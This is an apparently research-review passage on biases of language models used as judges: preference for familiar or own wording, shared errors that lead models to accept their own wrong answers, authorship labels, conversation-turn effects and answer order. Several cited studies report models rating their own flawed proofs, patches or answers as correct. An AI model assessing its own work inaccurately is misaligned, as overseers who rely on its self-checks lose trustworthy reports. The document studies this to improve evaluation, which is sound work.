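Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had much lower perplexity than those it rated 2, while the difference was small for summaries the experts gave those ratings. The perplexities come from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so they only approximate how familiar the text was to GPT-4. GPT-4 was also stricter than the experts, at least about factual consistency. A stricter judge gives its top rating to fewer, more extreme summaries, which could have lower perplexity on average even if familiarity affects its ratings no more than it affects the experts' ratings.

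Unlike the experts, GPT-4 also rated summaries higher when the article itself was easy to predict. Predictable articles probably lead to predictable summaries, so differences between articles may explain some of GPT-4's preference for predictable summaries. Those differences can't affect a choice among several summaries of the same article.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, express the bias as a correlation. For each text they calculate a likelihood score and an unfairness score:

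$$LS = \log P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}) \qquad US = \text{Score}_{\text{judge}} - \text{Score}_{\text{human}}$$

The judge's and the human scores are first rescaled to the same mean and range. The bias score is the rank correlation, over a dataset, between each text's likelihood ($LS$) and how much the judge overrates it relative to the human scores ($US$). It is 1 if the judge overrates texts in exact order of their likelihood, and 0 if likelihood and overrating are unrelated.

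The study tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of sentences describing structured data and of grammatical error corrections. Every bias score was positive. On the data sentences, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) and coverage of the data (0.40) than for fluency (0.26). This makes sense because likely sentences are usually fluent but can still leave out half the data. One weakness is that $LS$ measures the probability of the whole text, which falls with every added word, so a judge that only scored long sentences too low would also get a positive bias score.

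Ohi and colleagues reduce the bias by putting eight examples of it into the judge's prompt, together with the human scores. They choose the most extreme cases, either likely texts that the judge overrated or unlikely ones that it underrated. The comparison prompt also contains eight examples, but random ones. These are the overall results:

| Task and judge | Bias score, random examples | Bias score, chosen examples | Correlation with human scores, random examples | Correlation with human scores, chosen examples |
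|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sentences, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data sentences, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The chosen examples almost eliminated Llama's bias on the data sentences but left most of the bias in the other three cases. Agreement with people improved in all four cases, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. This method weakens the judge's response to wording, so it could change how a model ranks its own samples, which subtracting a constant authorship bonus cannot do.

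### Tests with newer models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether familiarity explains why judges favor related models. Judges from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from those families, but never answers they had written themselves. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. Answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families.

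In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, an answer's odds of winning were 1.35 times as high if it came from the judge's model family. When the researchers added the difference in likelihood between the two answers, this ratio fell to 1.12, a 61% reduction on the log-odds scale. The remaining effect was statistically significant. Adding human verdicts on quality, which they had for some of the pairs, didn't reduce the family effect.

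Familiarity statistically accounts for much of models' preference for answers from related models, but it may not cause that preference. Related models may share a standard of quality, which would make an answer both more predictable to the judging model and more highly rated by it. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

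Nik Khah and Bahreini compared texts that were more closely related and found almost no effect. They used two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training.

With length held constant, predictability barely affected which story the judges chose as better. The OLMo-2 judges favored the more predictable story by less than 3 percentage points in an average pair, and the Zephyr judges slightly favored the less predictable one. Only the OLMo-2 base model's preference was clearly different from zero. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a modest preference.

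Which text a model preferred also depended on the question. When asked which story was more creative, the finished Zephyr model favored the less predictable one. An earlier version of Zephyr chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time, the opposite of a preference for familiar text.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to remove the difference in training stage from the comparison, but they failed because the methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also ruined some of them. Anyone attempting the test that Awuni and colleagues call for would face the same problem, since unlikely wording is often worse.

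Model judges don't always rate very predictable text highly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes simple samplers that achieve very low perplexity by producing artificially predictable text. Three of four model judges ranked all of these samplers below all the properly trained models. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), one model's texts had a perplexity 4.6 times lower than another's, but a model judge rated the two equal in quality. The low-perplexity texts often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences, which makes text easier to predict but no better. Although the perplexities came from models other than the judges, these results suggest that familiarity helps only when a text has no obvious defects.

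*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model judge favored AI-written stories over human ones, contrary to human ratings, and suggested that the judge favors patterns it has learned. A preference for familiar wording could explain this result, but so could a general preference for model-written text.

### What perplexity leaves unexplained

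If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias would disappear among texts of equal perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open judges. For each judge, they split all outputs into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio within each group. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio was significantly above 1 for programming (1.48 on LiveCodeBench) and medical conversations (1.03 on HealthBench), and was 0.94 for following instructions (IFEval).

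The programming result contradicts the strict version of the familiarity account, though it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. Each group also spans a quarter of all outputs, a range wide enough that the judge's own programs may have lower perplexity than the others in their group, so familiarity could explain some of the remaining effect. The other three groups don't help settle this because they contain few of the judges' own outputs.

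Length mattered more than perplexity in Pombal and colleagues' programming data. Across all 12 judges, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well perplexity explains a judge's choice between answers in different languages. The judge compared a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these values shows that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge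 was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese answer than over another English answer. Taking language into account added the most explanatory power for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

But these perplexities reflect the content of the answers more than their wording. Before measuring them, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's usual style, and they counted only the words that carried the answer. This avoids penalizing an answer for its phrasing but also removes much of the familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues meant. Zhou and colleagues also warn that noise in their measurements may make perplexity look less important than it is.

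The disguise experiments in the previous section give mixed evidence about the role of familiarity. Familiarity could explain why synonyms made a judge favor its own answer less, because a model is usually less likely to choose a synonym than the word it originally used. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, which should have made that answer more familiar, it favored its own wrong answer even more. The experimenters didn't measure perplexity in either case, so this evidence is only indirect.

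### Familiarity among one model's samples

A judge that prefers familiar wording would favor candidates in the model's most habitual phrasing, even when that model wrote all of them. A constant authorship bonus would raise all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. No published study appears to have tested the familiarity effect on several samples from the same model. It is an inference from comparisons between different authors or, in Nik Khah and Bahreini, between different training stages.

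*RankAlign* (2025) measures the correlation between a model's log-odds of generating an answer and its log-odds of outputting "yes" when judging that answer. A high correlation wouldn't prove that the model prefers familiar wording, because a model that is accurate at both tasks should also generate the right answer and accept it.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a model's judgments of answers didn't simply follow its probabilities of generating them. The model was much more likely to generate some wrong answers than right ones, partly because the wrong answers were short, generic and close to the wording of the question. But when it judged the answers with "yes" or "no", it scored most of the right ones above most of the wrong ones.

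The effect on selection may be small. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how strongly judges preferred predictable stories when asked which story was better. If two samples have perplexities of 2.0 and 2.2, a difference of about 0.1 in average log-probability per token, the strongest preference they estimated would raise the chance of picking the more familiar sample by only about 0.7 percentage points. Even a preference five times as strong would add less than 4 points. The preference could matter more with 64 candidates than with two, because the most and least familiar samples will usually be further apart. The estimate comes from small models judging fiction, so other judges may respond more strongly.

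In a long solution, familiarity depends mostly on the wording of the steps and hardly at all on the final answer. Suppose two 200-token solutions differ only in the last token, which the model gave a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.05 in the other. The second answer is 16 times less likely, but the average log-probability per token differs by only 0.014. A judge that responds to average perplexity would hardly distinguish between these solutions, although its score for a one-word reply would depend entirely on the probability of that word.

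Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias, because wording that is familiar to one model is often familiar to others. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable each story was for a trained model than for its base version. When they compared trained models from both families on the same stories, the results correlated at 0.68 for stories by OLMo-2 and 0.80 for stories by Zephyr. Stureborg and colleagues also found their pattern using another model's perplexities, as did Ohi and colleagues for GPT-3.5.

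### When familiar wording is correct and when it isn't

A preference for familiar wording can help a judge when an error comes from sampling an unlikely token. Suppose a model is calculating the price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. In one sample, it writes that 60% of $5 is $3. In another, the sampler draws "$8" instead, although the model normally gives "$3" nearly all the probability at that point. The correct sentence is therefore also the more familiar one, and a judge that reacts to the surprising "$8" would reject the wrong answer.

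A preference for familiar wording can make rankings worse when the correct solution takes an unusual route. Suppose a problem asks for the total price of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted from $5 to $3. One sample adds $5 + $3 to get $8 per pair, then multiplies by eight to get $64. Another follows the model's usual template of numbered steps but omits the discount and multiplies 16 by $5 to get $80. If the model rarely solves such problems in pairs, the wrong solution may have lower perplexity. The preference would then favor $80, though a judge that can check the arithmetic may still choose $64.

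A familiar wording and a rarer one are often both correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* gives the example of "heart attack", which a model is more likely to write than a rarer term for the same thing, although a good judge should accept both. Choosing the familiar term does no harm if the candidates are otherwise the same. But if the rarer term appears in the more complete answer, the judge may pick the less complete one for its wording. The judges in the study by Ohi and colleagues similarly underrated unlikely sentences on how well they covered the data.

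## Why models accept their own wrong answers

Whatever led a model to a wrong answer is usually still present when the same model checks that answer, so it is likely to judge the answer correct. This can happen even if the model doesn't favor its own work or wording.

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The answer is $100, because $80 is 80% of the original price. Suppose also that in 70% of its samples, a model adds 20% to $80 and gets $96. If we ask it to check $96, it will probably solve the problem the same way, get $96 again and accept it. If we show it $100, it will probably reject it. It would do the same if another model had written both answers.

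A judge that re-solves the problem like this and picks the candidate that matches its result chooses correctly in only 30% of mixed pairs, the same rate at which the model's samples are right. The hard question in the earlier calculation had these same rates, and choosing between two samples lowered accuracy from 30% to 21.6%.

Checking works better on occasional slips than on mistakes the model makes every time. Suppose an item costs $80 after a 20% discount and the model has to find the original price. If it correctly divides $80 by 0.8 but writes $110 instead of $100, it probably won't write $110 again when it checks. Checking also works better when it uses a different method from the solution. A model that always adds 20% to $80 will get $96 each time it solves the problem, but it can catch the error by taking 20% off $96, which gives $76.80 rather than $80.

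### How much a check adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science. Each judge read a question and an answer, reasoned step by step, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the judge itself, from another model in its family (such as a larger Qwen3 model), or from a model in a different family.

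Their main measure, verifier gain, assumes that a program keeps sampling answers until the judge accepts one. If it can sample forever, the accepted answer is right as often as the judge's acceptances are, which is the judge's precision. Verifier gain is this precision minus the generator's accuracy $p$:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,T}{p\,T + (1-p)\,F} - p$$

Here $T$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The judge's precision is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.28) = 0.659, a gain of 5.9 percentage points over the generator's accuracy. If the judge accepted only 30% of wrong answers, its precision would be 0.818, a gain of 21.8 points.

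A judge's accuracy can be a poor measure of this gain. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

The formula pools all questions, but real resampling happens one question at a time, so Lu and colleagues ran the procedure for all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten tries per question. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten tries than with three.

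Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. Among the 21 models trained beyond the base stage, better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

To test whether similarity explains this, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into vectors and measured how close each pair of models was. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. False acceptance also increased with a second measure of similarity, the probability the judge assigned to the generator's text, corrected for text that was predictable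 to all judges. This measure is close to the familiarity discussed in the previous section, so familiar wording may contribute to the trend along with shared errors.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about facts, although self-checking added little on any of the tasks. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check without solving the puzzle again, while checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it. This fits the jacket example, where the best check was a different calculation.

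### Errors that have already survived a check

Another reason strong models gain so little from checking themselves, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that they already do so while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These rates are only a rough indication of how often models check their work, because a phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that a real check followed.

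Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong on its first attempt, 25 through slips that it can catch and 15 through misconceptions that it can't. If it doesn't check its work while solving, a later check catches the 25 slips and accepts the other 15 wrong answers, for a false acceptance rate of 37.5%. If it does check while solving, it corrects the slips before it answers, and the later check accepts all 15 remaining wrong answers. The false acceptance rate is then 100%, although the model is more accurate and no more biased.

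This explanation is compatible with shared error, because the remaining mistakes are those the model can't detect. But it means that a rising false acceptance rate isn't evidence that better models favor their own answers more strongly. The same applies to comparing models before and after reasoning training, which raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average but also raised their false acceptance of their own answers and lowered their gain from self-checking.

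Verifier gain also measures acceptance rather than ranking, so low gains from self-checking could come partly from leniency. In the earlier example of a judge with a pass mark, the constant one-point bonus leaves the ranking unchanged but would cut the gain from 28.7 to 14.6 percentage points for a generator that is right 60% of the time.

### Own errors and other models' errors

*Verification Mirage*, a study of medical images, tests whether judges are especially likely to accept their own errors by comparing them with other models' errors. Six open models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model wrote each one, for a total of 122,364 verdicts.

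Some judges accept almost anything, and some models make errors that judges in general accept. To separate these effects from self-preference, the researchers used a mixed-effects regression, which predicts the odds of acceptance from the judge, the generator, the dataset, and whether judge and generator are the same model. It also accounts for differences in how hard the questions and answers are to judge. A judge's odds ratio is how many times higher its odds of accepting an error are when the error is its own. If a judge accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For its own errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to 3.48, or a probability of 78%, and one of 8.53 raises them to 12.8, or 93%.

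The odds ratio was clearly above 1 for all six judges. A smaller experiment in the same paper adds the missing comparison with right answers, using 1,200 answers of which half were right. The last two columns show how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, in percentage points:

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
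|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the advantage was 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). If the difference is real, these judges find it harder to tell right from wrong among their own answers than among other models' answers. But the difference comes mostly from Gemma, Lingshu and Huatuo, and when the researchers measured it in odds instead of percentage points, it wasn't statistically significant for any single judge.

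Favoritism could explain the extra acceptance of right answers, but so could the model using the same knowledge to answer and to judge. A model that solves the question again when judging will tend to agree with its earlier answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The researchers also tested this more directly by hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt corrected only 8.3%. In 75.7% of cases the model repeated the same error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the rest it made a different error or gave an unclear answer. Because the model couldn't see its earlier answer, neither authorship nor a tendency to agree with the proposed answer can explain the repetition. This is the best evidence here that the error itself persists. However, the test used small models and difficult images, and stronger models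 may repeat their errors less often.

### Self-checking on olympiad proofs

Results vary more among stronger models. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and also judged them step by step. Overall, GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, and Claude accepted 56%.

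Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed errors most often in its own work. This could reflect self-preference, or Gemini's errors may be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions. All three judges, including Claude, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. A weak model can therefore be better at finding its own errors than a stronger model's, because its own are more obvious.

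Pandit and colleagues also found that on most problems, a model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence. A model that accepts all its own steps is right about exactly the ones it wrote correctly, so the two shares are equal. To raise the share it judges correctly above the share it wrote correctly, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

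### Judges that favor similar models

If shared errors cause false acceptance, a judge should also overrate other models that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

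The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that both models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their answers were independent. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ = 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413. If the observed agreement is 70%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49.

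Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

Across all models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Part of this is legitimate, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish cause, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Still, they measured similarity by which options the models chose, not how they wrote, so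 shared errors are a more natural explanation than shared style.

### Whether shared error is self-preference

Whether shared error counts as self-preference depends on the definition. It counts if self-preference means rating one's own answers higher than their quality warrants, compared with other authors' answers. A judge with the jacket misconception will overrate its own $96 answer and underrate another model's $100 answer. For someone using the judge to rank models, the result is the same as favoritism.

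If self-preference means favoring an answer because one wrote it, accepting a shared error doesn't count, since the judge would accept $96 from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues based their control on this distinction, replacing a judge's wrong answer with another model's. Researchers don't agree on how to use the term. Lu and colleagues compare accepting similar solutions to self-enhancement in people, while *Verification Mirage* treats a model's general preference for its own outputs as a rival explanation for why it accepts its own errors.

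The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy. Hiding the author's name, replacing words with synonyms or subtracting a fixed bonus can reduce an authorship effect, but won't correct the belief that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount. The narrower definition also fits within-model selection better, because there is no other author to compare with.

### What another model family changes

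A judge from another model family helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose an outside judge has the jacket misconception only 10% of the time. It then picks the right answer in 90% of mixed pairs, so choosing between two samples raises accuracy from 30% to 46.8%. When the generator judges its own samples, accuracy falls to 21.6%, and it would fall just as far with an outside judge that had the misconception as often as the generator.

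Models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

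Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of the items, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. So when one of these judges is wrong, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

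Their formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ judges are worth, given an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For these three judges it gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The errors of older and weaker open models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but making different errors doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different companies alone.

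The main drawback of an outside judge is that it may be less capable than the generator. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. This gave too much credit to models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too little to stronger ones. If 70% of the answers in the key are correct, a perfect model would score 70%. Real judges can do better, because a good solution may lead them to accept an answer they wouldn't have produced. But if the generator occasionally solves a problem that the judge can't, the judge may reject the correct sample that makes repeated sampling worthwhile.

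### Changing the check instead of the judge

The same model can also be kept but made to check differently. *Verification Mirage* proposes MirageCheck, a procedure for answers that the model has accepted. The model first solves the question again without seeing the old answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. The model answers that question in a fresh run, without seeing either earlier answer, and then decides in a last run which of the two the observation supports.

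With MirageCheck, the model accepted an average of 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% under the best earlier method. But it also rejected more right answers, so balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, where guessing gives 50%. MirageCheck can't help when the second attempt repeats the first error, because there is then no disagreement to test.

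Another option is to train the model to assess its own work honestly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separately trained judge easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that 76% depended on the quality of the proof and 24% on an accurate assessment of it. The model therefore gets 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

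After this training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored them itself. The proofs it scored highest were considerably better than its average proof. But the judge used for this comparison shared much of its training with the model, so both could have missed the same errors. In a larger search, the model again wrote and judged all the proofs, but mathematicians graded the final ones. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, so its self-checking must have caught many real errors.

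Such training can also help small models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at doing so, and also got better at checking solutions from a different model. A model can therefore improve at finding errors without a second model family at inference time, although misconceptions that the training doesn't correct will still lead it to produce wrong answers and accept them.

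## How authorship labels, conversation turns and order change a judgment

A judge can give the same text different scores depending on how the prompt presents it. The prompt may name an answer's author, and it may show the answer as the model's own earlier reply or as text from the user. It also has to put one answer before the other. If only these details vary, the text's quality and wording can't explain a change in the score.

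### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Label experiments with real model names are hard to interpret because the names carry reputations. Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude seemed to favor itself and Gemini to underrate itself, but both may only have reacted to the names' reputations. The 2024 label swap by Panickssery and colleagues has a further problem because the judges could also respond to the style of each summary.

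*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids both problems. Its labels read only "your own selection" or "another language model", and the judges rate choices rather than prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same ten models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. All the wording came from the list, so the selections didn't carry any model's writing style. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

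Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. The researchers then controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. The remaining preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

For the labeled test, the researchers matched each judge's own selections with others that it had rated about equally, and showed every selection under both labels. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Who had really made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by 0.19 to 0.65 points, but they differed in how the gap arose. These are some of the changes from the unlabeled ratings:

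| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Like Gemini, six judges gave their own work a bonus and everyone else's a penalty. The split between bonus and penalty is less certain than the overall gap, because only the labeled prompts included the purpose of the selection.

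The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. A label can therefore raise a judge's ratings of some qualities while lowering its ratings of others.

If a prompt labels every candidate as the model's own, most of this effect should cancel because each candidate gets the same bonus. A prompt that labels only one can favor that candidate, for instance by asking whether a new answer improves on "your previous answer". Leaving the labels out avoids the problem. Model names may work differently. Disclosing them slightly reduced self-preference in the medical study, possibly because models often don't connect their own name with themselves, as when GPT-5 treated GPT-5 as unreleased.

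### Answers in the model's own turn

A conversation can also imply authorship without stating it. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of user and model turns, so anything in a model turn looks like the model's own work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) using SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for which a project's tests show whether a code change (a patch) works. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a 10-point scale. In one condition, the model rated the patch in a new conversation, where the user presented it as a proposal. In another, the patch was in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

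They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
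|---|---|---|
| User's turn, fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11% |

GPT-5 recognized almost all of the failures in a fresh conversation, so an inability to see its own errors can't explain the drop. The format alone doesn't explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they were in its own turn. The drop appeared only when the model had actually written the text in its turn. Khullar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognizes its own answer in some way, but they don't establish how. They also cite Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models correct errors from outside sources but miss identical errors in their own output.

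Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings under different stated authors typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale, though this check used ratings of security, not correctness. The shift in the label study was not much larger, since 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range and half a point out of 10 is about 5%. The conversation turn can have a much larger effect than either.

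### Why the turn matters for ranking

The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would have left it unchanged. Part of the difference may come from the top of the scale, since a patch already rated 9 can't gain much. Either way, the ratings lose information about which patch is better.

This is a bias that can survive even when one model wrote all the candidates. Suppose a judge in a fresh conversation gives a working patch 7 points and a failing patch 5, and that the model's own turn adds 1 point to the working patch and 2.5 to the failing one:

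| How the judge sees the two patches | Working patch | Failing patch | Lead of the working patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the user, fresh conversation | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Both in the model's own turn | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Failing patch in the model's turn, working patch from the user | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The top row corresponds to sampling candidates in separate conversations and pasting them into a new prompt for the judge, so no candidate looks like something the model has just said. The middle row corresponds to a prompt such as "write three solutions and pick the best", where the model drafts and chooses within one response. The correct patch still wins, but by so little that noise or familiar wording could reverse the result. The drafts also aren't independent, because the model reads the earlier ones while writing the later ones.

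The bottom row is the riskiest arrangement, because the model's first answer is still in the conversation and the alternatives come from the user. It helps if the first answer is right, since the working patch would then lead 8 to 5.

Khullar and colleagues had models rate one patch at a time rather than choose between several, so we can only infer the effect on selection. Their AUROC also compares patches for different problems, and choosing between two patches for the same problem may be harder. The AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation suggests that the failures in this test were unusually easy to spot.

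### Which answer comes first

Even when candidates share an author, a label and a turn, they must appear in different positions. Researchers usually measure position bias by the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the judge prefers a different answer after the two swap places. In the 2024 summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, the flip rate was 25% for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

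Awuni and colleagues explain that random noise alone can't produce a flip rate above 50%. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability $p$ regardless of the order. Two independent verdicts then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability $q$ flips with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which can be as high as 1. If Llama 2 had chosen only by position, a flip rate of 89% would mean that it picked the same position about 94% of the time. For GPT-3.5, it would be 70%.

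The best current models are far more stable. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had 15 language models judge 1,850 pairs in both orders without writing an explanation. These are some of the flip rates:

| Judge | Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | Hard questions of correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% |
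| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.7% |

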